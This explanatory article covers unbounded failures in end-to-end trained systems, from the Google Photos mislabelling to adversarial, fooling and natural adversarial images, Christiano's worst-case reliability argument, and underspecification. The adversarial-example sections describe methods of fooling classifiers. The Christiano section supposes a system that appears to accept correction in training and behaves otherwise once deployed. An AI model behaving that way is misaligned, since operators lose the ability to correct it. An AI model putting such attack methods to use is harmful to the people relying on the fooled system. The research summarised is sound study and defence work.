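# Unbounded failure in decision systems trained end to end

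## What end-to-end training is and what makes a failure unbounded

In end-to-end training, engineers fit a single machine-learning model that turns raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the picture from a car's cameras, into a decision, and they write no rules for the steps between. Systems built this way label photographs, steer cars and play board games. Many are right almost all the time, but when one goes wrong, it may make an error that no sensible person would. The best-known early example comes from Google Photos, an app that sorts its users' pictures by what they show.

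Google released its Photos app in May 2015. Within a couple of months, Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that it had filed photographs of him and a friend, both Black, under "gorillas". There were about 80 such photographs, according to The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (2021). Yonatan Zunger, a Google executive, replied that the error was "100% not OK", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*.

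The app had mislabelled pictures before. It had tagged dogs as horses in May, and Zunger said, in ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015), that it had labelled people of all races as dogs. The error in Alciné's case was formally the same, but the harm came from a long history of racists comparing Black people to apes, and a collection of labelled photographs does not contain that history.

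Accounts of the cause differ. Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the company had included too few photographs of Black people in the training data and had asked too few employees to try the feature before launch (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, 2023). Dario Amodei, who had worked at Google and had just moved to OpenAI, said in an interview that the system had never encountered a person with a different skin colour (Conn, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, 2016). The two employees interviewed by the Times had worked on the technology, so their milder account deserves more weight.

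Google responded by blocking the app from using the label at all. WIRED tested the app with 40,000 images for *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) and found that searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing, although searches for baboons and orangutans worked. In 2023 The New York Times could find no primates in the app except lemurs, and a Google spokesman said that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". This block is a guard, a component outside the learned model that overrules it by a fixed rule. It kept the app from repeating the insult in those words, but it also kept users from finding their photos of gorillas by searching for the word.

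### How a network learns from a loss

Google Photos relied on a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. The input is a list of numbers giving the brightness and colour of each pixel in a photograph. The network multiplies these by parameters, adds up the products, typically sets any negative sum to zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own parameters. The last layer produces one score for each label the designers allowed, and a final formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The network's answer is the label with the highest probability. That probability is the model's confidence, and it may not match how often answers given with that confidence are right.

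Before training, the model's parameters are random and its answers are useless. To improve the answers, engineers need a loss, a formula that compares the model's output with the right answer and gives a single number, larger for worse outputs. For each parameter, the training algorithm calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers it. The slopes of the loss with respect to all the parameters make up the gradient, hence the name gradient training.

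A model with one parameter, w, can show the procedure. Suppose the model computes w times x, the input x is 2, the right answer is 6, and w starts at 1. The output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error with respect to w is −16, so raising w slightly reduces the error. Raising w by one tenth of the slope's size, or 1.6, brings w to 2.6, the output to 5.2 and the squared error to 0.64. Training a large network repeats this arithmetic for millions or billions of parameters at once, on one batch of examples after another.

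No one writes down what a gorilla looks like. The designers state what they want only through the loss and their choice of examples. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right label. If a network gives a photograph of a man 5 percent for "person" and 90 percent for "gorilla", the loss is about 3.0. The loss is the same if it gives a photograph of a Norfolk terrier 5 percent for the right breed and 90 percent for Norwich terrier, because the formula doesn't depend on how the rest of the probability is divided among the wrong labels.

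*A hierarchical loss and its problems when classifying non hierarchically* describes the same property using a tree of labels. Cross-entropy corresponds to a "flat" tree, in which every class hangs from one root and all wrong classes are equally far from the right one. If Google trained Photos in the standard way, the training would have penalized an error like the one in Alciné's photographs no more than confusing two breeds of terrier. A tree with more levels might not have helped, because one based on biology would place people and gorillas close together, as great apes, and treat the error as minor.

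### One network or several parts

Engineers have built self-driving cars both as modular systems and as systems trained end to end. The modular design is older, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes it as a line of parts. Localisation works out where the car is on a map. Perception finds the other road users and estimates their positions and speeds, prediction forecasts their paths over the next several seconds, planning picks a trajectory, and control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. A person can read what each part passes to the next, such as a box around a cyclist or a line for the cyclist's likely path. The planner commonly consists of hand-written rules, and an engineer can add a rule that the car must never plan a path through a box.

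*End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines an end-to-end driving system as a "fully differentiable" program that turns raw sensor data into a plan or control commands. Differentiable means that the gradient can be passed backwards from the final loss through every step to the first. An if-then rule in the middle would break that chain, because a small change in a parameter usually doesn't change the rule's outcome, which makes the gradient zero.

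Chen and colleagues trace the idea to ALVINN, a 1988 system in which a simple network took input from a camera and a laser range finder and produced a steering command. The scale has changed since then. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, who favour the approach, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (2024) replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single network.

A third design falls between these two. The network still has a perception part that outputs boxes and a prediction part that outputs paths, but engineers train all the parts together on one final loss, which usually measures the quality of the plan. Chen and colleagues count this as end-to-end and note that several of the best systems take this form. An engineer can still inspect the boxes, but the parts also pass internal numbers to each other, so correct boxes don't guarantee that the planner has used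 them.

The designs therefore form a scale. At one end, hand-written rules make the decision and learned parts only supply facts. Next are systems in which every part is a trained network with its own target, then systems whose parts are trained jointly, and finally a single network with nothing readable inside. The argument for moving toward a single network is that separately trained parts have separate targets. A detector that scores well on finding objects in general may not be the best one for the planner, and errors can accumulate from part to part. Whether modular systems nonetheless fail less badly is disputed.

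### What the average leaves out

Whatever the design, what training minimises is an average:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here f is the model, x an input, y the right answer for it, and ℓ the loss. E is the average over the training distribution, the population of inputs from which the training data came. In practice, engineers average over the examples they have. For a car that learns by imitation, x is the scene, y is what a human driver did, and ℓ measures how far the model's action is from the driver's. A system that learns by trial and error maximises average reward instead. Amodei gave Conn everyday examples of such averages: the fraction of images classified correctly, the fraction of words a speech recogniser gets right, and the fraction of Go games won.

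Each input counts toward this average in proportion to how often it occurs. An input that occurs once in a billion draws has about a one in a thousand chance of appearing among a million training examples, and if it does not appear, it has no influence on the parameters. Out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike anything the training distribution produces, have no weight however large the training set is. Amodei's example was a speech recogniser trained on unaccented American speakers against a clean background, which does very well on similar speech and "performs terribly" on accented or noisy speech. A good average does not show where the bad cases lie, and in 2016 he worried about systems that "fail unpredictably" once people deploy them.

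Rare errors can still matter when a system is widely used. Google Photos had 500 million users by the time of WIRED's test. If each of them had stored a thousand pictures, an error with a one-in-a-billion chance per picture would have happened about 500 times.

The average can also hide how bad an error is. Suppose two models each make a million decisions and get 1,000 wrong. Each of model A's errors causes a loss of one unit. So do 999 of model B's errors, but the other causes a loss of ten million. Both models are 99.9 percent accurate, but A's total loss is 1,000 units and B's is 10,000,999, roughly ten thousand times as much. An ordinary test is also unlikely to reveal B's large error. If that error occurs once in a million decisions, a test of 100,000 decisions will miss it about nine times in ten.

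Cross-entropy does not close the gap. It penalizes confident errors more than hesitant ones, and the penalty has no upper limit, but it grows slowly. Giving the right label a probability of one in a million produces a loss of 13.8, less than five times the terrier's 3.0. The penalty also depends on the model's confidence, not on how much damage the error does.

The obvious fix is to include the damage in ℓ. *The Real-World-Weight Cross-Entropy Loss Function* (Ho and Wookey, 2020) does this by weighting each kind of mistake by its real-world cost. The average of such a loss would separate A from B, so averaging alone isn't the problem. But someone has to supply the weights. A classifier with 1,000 labels can confuse them in 999,000 ways, and nobody at Google seems to have thought of the damaging one before Alciné posted it.

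Weighting errors by their costs during training can do harm even when those costs are known. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) examined two applications, one of them the diagnosis of pneumonia, where a missed case is far worse than a false alarm. In both, it was better to train without the unequal costs and adjust the predictions afterwards, because a model trained with very unequal weights learns less about how to tell the cases apart. For example, if a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should act on any predicted probability above 10 percent. This adjustment works for two outcomes whose costs people understand, but it does not help with an error that nobody has thought of.

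### What "unbounded" means

"Unbounded failure" is not a standard technical term. Here it means a failure in which nothing in the model limits how far its output can be from sensible behaviour. The only limits are the set of possible outputs and whatever surrounds the model. Such failures are usually not literally unbounded. A classifier with 1,000 labels can never produce a 1,001st, and a car's steering lock, the mechanical stop at the end of the wheels' travel, limits any steering command. But these bounds are nearly useless, because "gorilla" was on the list of labels and the steering lock allows the wheels to turn fully at motorway speed. A useful bound would have to depend on the situation, for example by limiting the steering angle according to the car's speed and whether a lorry is alongside.

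Someone who calls a failure unbounded may mean that the output is far from anything sensible, that the harm is very large, or that nobody has proved a limit. These are different claims, and one can easily be true without the others. A photo app that labels a bus as an ostrich is wildly wrong but does no harm. The label in Alciné's case was biologically a near miss, yet the harm was serious. On the road, a small error can be deadly. A car that holds a heading two degrees off for two seconds at 30 metres per second drifts about two metres sideways, enough to put it partly into the next lane.

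The lack of a proven limit on a model's failures reflects what engineers know, so the model may still run for years without doing anything strange. Such a record should not reassure anyone much, because researchers have used adversarial examples to get bizarre outputs from models with excellent records. Adversarial examples are inputs deliberately chosen or altered to make a model err.

### Average and worst case

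A proven limit matters more when people cannot tolerate the failure. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), argued in 2018 that powerful systems need more than good average performance on the training distribution. Because such a system might do irreversible damage quickly, he argued, it must never fail too badly, even on new kinds of input or with small probability. He had earlier defined a catastrophe as an event that people are unwilling to let happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 miles an hour in a residential street and hitting a pedestrian.

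Christiano's formal model shows why average reward cannot capture this. An agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each of a series of episodes, and a judge can tell from the record of any episode, real or invented, whether it is catastrophic. If only reward counted, one catastrophe in a million episodes would lower the average by at most a millionth, and a barely noticeable improvement in the other episodes would make up for it. Christiano therefore scores an agent on two numbers that cannot be traded for each other, the probability of any catastrophe and the reward earned if there is none. He also assumes that some way of acting avoids catastrophe in any environment. One reader thought this a strong assumption. If the judge looks only at outcomes, some environments will produce a disaster no matter how the agent behaves.

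The same reader doubted that the special effort was needed, arguing that even a fairly weak system, if built to accept correction from its operators, would understand enough to avoid catastrophes in practice. If worst-case guarantees proved too hard or required too many resources, aiming for that disposition alone might be enough. Another reader answered that the disposition also has to come from training. A system can appear willing to accept correction on every input in the training distribution and behave differently after deployment, so a worst-case method may be necessary to produce the disposition at all. The first reader largely accepted this.

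The objection is strongest for systems with some general understanding of what a disaster is. A network that maps camera images to steering angles has no evident understanding of this kind to fall back on. Christiano, however, wants worst-case guarantees only against malign failures, where a system meets something new and goes on acting competently towards a goal that nobody intended. He thinks it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures altogether, where the system performs badly in a new situation. By that division, the Google Photos error was benign, and so is a car's swerve at an odd shadow. On his argument, engineers still have to make such errors rare and keep them away from places where a single one would be ruinous.

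## Why image classifiers give confident answers to altered or meaningless images

Image classifiers are useful for studying benign failures of this kind because a researcher can keep the network fixed, change the picture and read the new probabilities. Between 2013 and 2019, several groups did this and found networks that labelled meaningless static with more than 99 percent confidence, and one that classified a toy turtle as a rifle from most angles. Simple arithmetic explains much of why networks give such answers.

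### From pixels to percentages

A 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph of a school bus has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, which gives a classifier 150,528 inputs, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Most of the networks in these studies were convolutional. The first layer of a convolutional network slides small grids of weights (parameters that multiply the inputs) across the picture, and each grid produces a large number wherever it meets a certain local pattern, such as an edge. Later layers combine these numbers into responses to larger patterns, such as a wheel or a row of windows. A step usually called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, sets negative sums to zero. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, usually produce 1,000 final scores, one for each label.

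A score can be any number, positive or negative. The formula that turns scores into probabilities is softmax:

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K))

Here s_k is the score of label k, K is the number of labels, and exp(s) is 2.718… raised to the power s. Suppose there are only three labels, and the photograph scores 5 for "school bus", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "ostrich". The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 percent.

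Softmax, which converts a classifier's scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 100 from every score shrinks each exponential by the same factor, which cancels, so the probabilities don't change. A picture that matches every label badly can therefore get the same percentages as one that matches "school bus" well. The probabilities must also add up to 100 percent over the known labels, which leaves no share for "none of these". The closest the classifier can get to that answer is an even spread, such as 0.1 percent for each of 1,000 labels. Ordinary training never uses an even spread as a target, because every training picture has a correct label and cross-entropy falls as that label's probability rises.

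In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The network had no label for digits, yet the probability it gave its top label averaged 80 percent, compared with 95 percent on CIFAR-10's own test pictures.

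### How tiny changes add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a network could mislabel a picture that people could hardly tell from one it had labelled correctly. They used a program to search for the smallest change to a photograph that would produce a wrong label of their choice. For AlexNet, an influential ImageNet classifier from 2012, they chose "ostrich". They printed a random selection of the altered photographs, all of which AlexNet had labelled "ostrich". The distortion averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary digital image.

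The direction of a change to an image evidently affects accuracy much more than its size. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to zero with deliberately chosen distortions of about 0.06. Random noise about 16 times as large left the accuracy at 51 percent, even though a person could hardly read the digits.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this with the simplest kind of classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the pixel values. In such a classifier the lead of "school bus" over "ostrich" is also a weighted sum:

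lead = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_nx_n

Suppose someone can change each pixel value by a small amount ε. They reduce the lead most by lowering the pixel values that have positive weights and raising those that have negative weights. The total reduction is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, ε × (|w_1| + … + |w_n|).

For the bus photograph, n is 150,528. If the average size of a weight is 0.01 (an invented figure) and ε is 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, the lead falls by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the lead was originally 3 and only these two labels matter, the probability of "school bus" drops from 95 percent to 5 percent.

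With random noise of the same size, the increases and decreases mostly cancel. If every weight has a size of 0.01, the typical shift is ε × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.015, so the lead of 3 hardly changes. A change in the worst direction shifts the lead almost 400 times as much as a typical random one. An ordinary test set contains plenty of accidental variation but almost none in the worst direction, so the network can pass easily.

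Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a deep network behaves much like a single weighted sum, because designers favour nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. To test this, they calculated the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel instead of each parameter, then changed every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raised the loss. On MNIST they used a change of 0.25, which is visible but leaves the digits readable. A network built from linear pieces then misclassified 89.4 percent of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers.

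Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that networks are highly nonlinear and that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets scattered densely among normal images, as fractions are among the real numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues instead found adversarial examples across broad stretches. Once they had moved an image far enough in a direction that led to a wrong label, almost any larger step in that direction also gave a wrong label. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted".

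If a network behaved like a single weighted sum around a picture, the original and the altered version would lie on the same linear piece of the function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that the function bends more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one. This refutes the claim that the slope is constant between the two pictures. Small changes to many pixels can still add up to a large change in the output even when the slope varies, and attacks designed on the linear assumption do work. But the finding makes it hard to argue that networks fail simply because they are too linear.

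### Confidence far from the data

An adversarial example usually closely resembles a real photograph, but Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from random images. Their program repeatedly mutated the images and kept those that raised the network's confidence in some label. They had hoped to get recognisable pictures. Instead, when the network was one that classified handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced static that the network labelled as a digit with 99.99 percent confidence.

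AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, its median confidence across 1,000 labels was only 22 percent, although confidence reached 99 percent for 45 of them. When the program instead built images from regular shapes and repeated patterns, the median was 88 percent after 5,000 rounds. People couldn't have named the objects in these images, but the images did have some of the objects' features. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. A classifier only has to tell its labels apart, and red stitching may be enough to separate baseballs from the other 999 labels, even when the image contains no ball.

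Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a classifier divides the whole space of possible images among its labels, so each label's region is far larger than the part that real photographs occupy. An image far from the region's boundaries can then get high confidence without resembling any photograph.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding a label for "none of these". They retrained AlexNet with a 1,001st label, using 9,000 fooling images as examples. The median confidence that the program could reach with new images fell from 88 percent to 12 percent. The same remedy failed with handwritten digits, where even after 15 rounds of retraining the program could still find unrecognisable images that the network labelled with 99.99 percent confidence. The researchers suspected that the results differed because the patterned images were easier to tell from photographs than from digits.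 If so, an extra label helps against meaningless images that look distinctive and resemble the examples used in training.

A search isn't always necessary. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 lists of random numbers to a digit network, which gave more than 50 percent to some digit in 98 percent of cases. About half of those random numbers were below zero, however, and no pixel can have a negative brightness, so the inputs were further from any digit than real static would be. Hein and colleagues used static within the allowed range, and their digit network's top probability averaged only 46 percent. (Their CIFAR-10 network was less cautious, at 82.5 percent.)

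Hein and colleagues proved that moving an input far enough from the data can push a ReLU network's confidence toward 100 percent. A ReLU is flat below zero and a straight line above it. A network made of ReLUs and weighted sums therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region every score is a linear function of the input, plus a constant. Multiplying all of an input's numbers by a larger and larger factor moves it outward along a straight line. The input can't re-enter a region it has left, because each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate. Unless two scores tie for the highest rate, the top score's lead grows without limit and the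 probability of its class approaches 100 percent.

If a classifier gives two labels scores of 2x and x for an input x, the scores differ by 1 at x = 1, and the first label gets a probability of 73 percent. At x = 10 the scores differ by 10, and the probability rises to 99.995 percent. It rises only because the input is larger, although the input contains no new evidence for the first label.

The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers (layers that add their input back to their output), if the networks use ReLUs or a close variant and pool by taking maxima or averages. No two labels may have identical weights in any region, though Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would hardly ever break this condition. The result holds for almost every direction. It also assumes that input values can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply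 to images, whose pixel values stop at 1.

Hein and colleagues multiplied static by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9 percent confidence, which was always possible. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for a digit network to 28 for a network trained on house numbers. They then cut the values back to the allowed range, so that the results were proper images again. On each of the four datasets, at least 98.7 percent of these images still got more than 95 percent confidence. This result is experimental and has not been proved, but it leaves little reason to expect the limit on pixel values to prevent high confidence on static.

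Engineers can't fix this by adjusting the scores afterwards. Dividing all of them by a constant before softmax, a common way to make a network less confident, only changes how far an image must be from the training data before confidence nears 100 percent. Hein and colleagues also retrained their networks to be unsure about static. This greatly lowered the false confidence with little or no loss of accuracy, but multiplying an image by a large enough factor still brought it back.

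Some classifiers don't have this problem. A radial basis function network scores an input by how close it lies to stored examples. When an input is far from all of them, every score approaches zero, and softmax spreads the probability almost evenly across the classes. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested such a network on their random inputs, it made no confident errors. But it generalised poorly, and they could not train deeper versions well. ReLU networks are useful partly because they can extend a pattern to pictures unlike any in the training data, but this also makes them confident about pictures they have no grounds to classify.

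### Real objects and untouched photographs

Adversarial examples can work on physical objects seen from many viewpoints, which was in doubt for some years because a slight change of angle or lighting often destroyed the effect. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) 3D-printed a turtle with a colour pattern computed to mislead a classifier on average over many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions. They chose the wrong label, "rifle", at random. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier from Google, labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints, gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in 2. It labelled a baseball with a pattern for "espresso" as espresso in 59 of 100 photographs and as a baseball in 10. Without the patterns, it labelled both objects correctly every time.

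Athalye and colleagues had full access to the network's parameters. Their turtle shows that a physical object can cause such an error when seen through a camera, but it doesn't show how often a classifier fails when nobody is trying to fool it.

In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues moved and rotated objects without changing their surfaces. They rendered 30 realistic computer models of things found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck, against a plain background. Inception-v3 labelled 83 percent of the images correctly when the objects were in ordinary poses. When the positions and rotations were random, its median accuracy per object was 3 percent.

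That drop somewhat exaggerates the weakness, because random placement often put an object so far from the camera that it looked small, and most of the correct answers came from closer views. But rotating an object just 8 to 10 degrees from a pose that the network had labelled correctly could also cause an error.

The wrong answers also varied widely. Across the 30 objects, Inception-v3 used 990 of its 1,000 labels, and it gave 797 of them as wrong answers with a confidence above 70 percent. For a classifier, "unbounded" means that a wrong answer can be almost any label on the list, rather than only a similar object, such as a lorry or a tram for a tilted bus. The network was less confident when wrong, with a typical top probability of 21 percent against 41 percent when right, so a confidence threshold would have caught many of the errors.

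Image classifiers also fail on real, unaltered photographs. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet labels, chosen so that confusing any two would be an egregious error, such as labelling a Persian cat as a candle. They deleted every photograph that ResNet-50, a widely used network, labelled correctly, and then picked clear images from the rest by hand. The resulting set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, labelled about 2 percent of them correctly. Classifiers usually get at least 90 percent right on ordinary pictures with the same labels, and Hendrycks and colleagues put their graduate students' accuracy on ImageNet-A at roughly 90 percent.

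The 98 percent failure rate applies to pictures chosen because they fooled one network, not to ordinary photographs. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed the automatic filter, or about one in nine, and only 80 of these went into the final set. Even one in nine is probably too high as an error rate, because users of photo sites supplied the labels and some of the pictures may not have shown a clear dragonfly. The 2 percent accuracy does show that the networks share failures, since the chosen pictures fooled a different network almost every time.

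Some of the mistakes had recognisable causes. Networks associated snow with shovels, wood with nails and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. In each case they relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the network is supposed to recognise. Other errors were harder to explain. In successive images of a swimming alligator, the label kept changing, and the answers included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

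Hendrycks and colleagues built a second set, ImageNet-O, from 2,000 pictures of things that fit none of the classifier's categories. They chose pictures that ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence. When they used DenseNet-121's confidence to tell these pictures from ordinary ones, the result was close to chance.

### Flaws or real features

Separately trained networks can misclassify the same altered images, which needs explaining because networks with random flaws should fail on different ones. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the MNIST training images into two halves and training separate networks on each. They took altered digits computed for a network trained on the first half and raised the distortion to 0.1. A network trained on the second half misclassified 43 percent of these digits, compared with 2.7 percent when the distortion was random noise of the same size. Goodfellow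 and colleagues attributed such agreement to similar weights. When their deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, the two models gave the same wrong answer 85 percent of the time.

That doesn't explain why different networks should learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a classifier's success on normal data to "a Potemkin village", a convincing front with no understanding of the concepts behind it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued nearly the opposite, that the weights respond to patterns that do predict the label, although people can't see them and small changes can reverse them.

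They made this precise for tasks with two labels, written as y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns an image x into a number, with an average of zero over the data. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if the average is still positive after an adversary has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

useful: E[y·f(x)] > 0

robustly useful: E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

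Suppose that y·f(x) averages 0.5 for some faint texture, and that invisible changes can move f by 0.8 in either direction. On untouched pictures, the texture points towards the right label. After the worst change, the average is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the texture points towards the wrong label. Training minimises the average loss on untouched pictures only, so the network will use the texture whenever it helps, just as it uses ears or a tail.

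In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist in real data. They gave each CIFAR-10 photograph a new label, chosen without regard to what it showed, then altered the photograph slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it that label. To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone, and it reached good accuracy on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. It could hardly have learned this from anything a person can see in the training pictures, since their visible content did not match the labels. The alterations to pictures labelled "cat" must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

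In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started with a network that adversarial training had made resistant to small changes, and rebuilt the training images so that they contained mainly the features this network used. An ordinary network trained on the rebuilt images was accurate and also fairly resistant, although it had received no adversarial training itself. When they rebuilt the images from a normal network instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance. However, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study of the dispute, notes that taking the fragile features out of the training data also lowered accuracy on natural images.

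Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example works this way. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that exploit no useful feature and from which a new network can learn nothing general, so some adversarial examples are simply flaws. Despite its title, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) grants that the account explains well both why adversarial examples exist and why they carry over from one network to another.

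The linear account and the features account are more compatible than they sound. The first describes how many small changes can shift a score by a large amount, and the second explains why the weights point in directions where small changes matter. But they have different implications for engineers. If adversarial examples were only flaws, a better design or more data might remove them as a by-product of better accuracy. If many of them come from features that predict the label, training for accuracy alone favors keeping those features, and engineers must train for robustness separately, as adversarial training does. The first experiment is strong evidence for the features account, at least for CIFAR-10.

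### What carries over to newer models

The networks in these experiments are at least seven years old, so their error rates should not be read as estimates for current systems. Researchers are still studying the problem after a decade of proposed attacks, defences and explanations, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent example. The claim in its title is about a whole family of networks and does not give a failure rate for any product.

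Many current systems are multimodal models, which take pictures and text together and answer in words. The mechanisms apply to them unevenly. They still end in a softmax, but it gives probabilities for the next piece of text instead of for a fixed list of labels. A multimodal model can therefore write that a picture shows nothing recognisable, which AlexNet could not, but whether it does so when it should depends on its training.

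An image classifier's output is a differentiable function of the pixel values, so for any picture there is a direction in which small changes to the pixels increase the classifier's error the most. How much they increase it has to be measured on each model.

Hein and colleagues' theorem does not apply to most of these models. Most are transformers, which multiply internal numbers by one another and rescale them at each layer, so their scores are not made of linear pieces. The theorem therefore cannot be used to predict whether they will be extremely confident far from the data.

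A model that answers in words can also make a wider range of errors, because it can respond to a photograph of a school bus with any text, while a classifier with 1,000 labels can only mistake the bus for one of 999 other things.

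## Why models with the same test score fail differently on new data

Suppose an engineer trains a network to recognise cows from 10,000 photographs. Half show a cow standing on grass, and the other half show something else with no grass. A network that responds to the shape of a cow gets every picture right, and so does one that responds to grass. If the engineer tests them on another 2,000 pictures from the same source, both score 100 percent again. Their answers differ only on pictures such as a cow on a beach, which the grass network misses, or an empty meadow, which it labels "cow".

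Grass is a shortcut here, and a rule that uses it does as well on both the loss and the test as one that uses the cow's shape. With two yes-or-no features there are four kinds of picture, and the data contain only two of them, so four rules fit perfectly: "shape", "grass", "shape or grass" and "shape and grass". With ten such features there are 1,024 kinds of picture. If the data cover 500 of them, each of the other 524 can get either label, so 2^524 rules fit all the training and test data.

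Training favors some of these rules over others. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarizes earlier research as finding that networks tend to learn the easier features, as long as those are enough to get the labels right. A patch of green is probably easier to learn than the outline of a cow seen from every side. In real photographs shown in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), recognition programs identified cows on alpine pastures but missed or mislabelled cows on a beach. The paper's main data came from twenty camera traps, which are automatic cameras that record wildlife. Programs trained on pictures from some locations did poorly on pictures from the others, especially when naming the animal.

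### Networks that differ only by chance

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same test score. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on data from other sources.

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic forecast with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early counts determine only that difference. If β is 0.3 and D is 5, the rate is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 per day. If β is 0.15 and D is 20, it is 0.15 − 0.05, which is also 0.1. Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well, but the equations predict that about 6 percent of the population will be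 infected at the peak if D is 5, and about 30 percent if D is 20. D'Amour and colleagues got peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the initial value of D they used in fitting.

To look for the same effect in neural networks, researchers trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that determines its starting parameters and other chance choices in training. They compared the resulting networks on the usual test and on stress tests, which check behaviour that the usual test doesn't measure.

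Fifty copies of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on the usual test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so one copy might get 24 percent right and another 15. A copy's score on the usual test predicted almost nothing about its score on the pixelated pictures. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions, two copies gave different answers for 51 percent of the pictures on average, compared with 25 percent for ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object.

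D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT, a language model. They trained it five times from scratch and adapted each version 20 times to the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0 and 96.5 percent accurate, but they differed much more in how far they relied on gender stereotypes, such as ruling out the doctor as the person "she" refers to. The correlation between a model's gender associations for professions and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across very different types of model, so chance differences in training produced about as much variation as differences in design.

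Fifteen models for predicting acute kidney injury, trained on the records of 703,782 patients, had similar scores on the usual test. D'Amour and colleagues then shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell and varied more from model to model. Two networks that differed only in their random seed both changed some of their decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

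The evidence from medical images was more mixed. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more from one another in performance on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the usual test, and this was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Ten networks for diagnosing skin conditions seemed to vary systematically for only one skin type (p = 0.03), a result that D'Amour and colleagues called exploratory.

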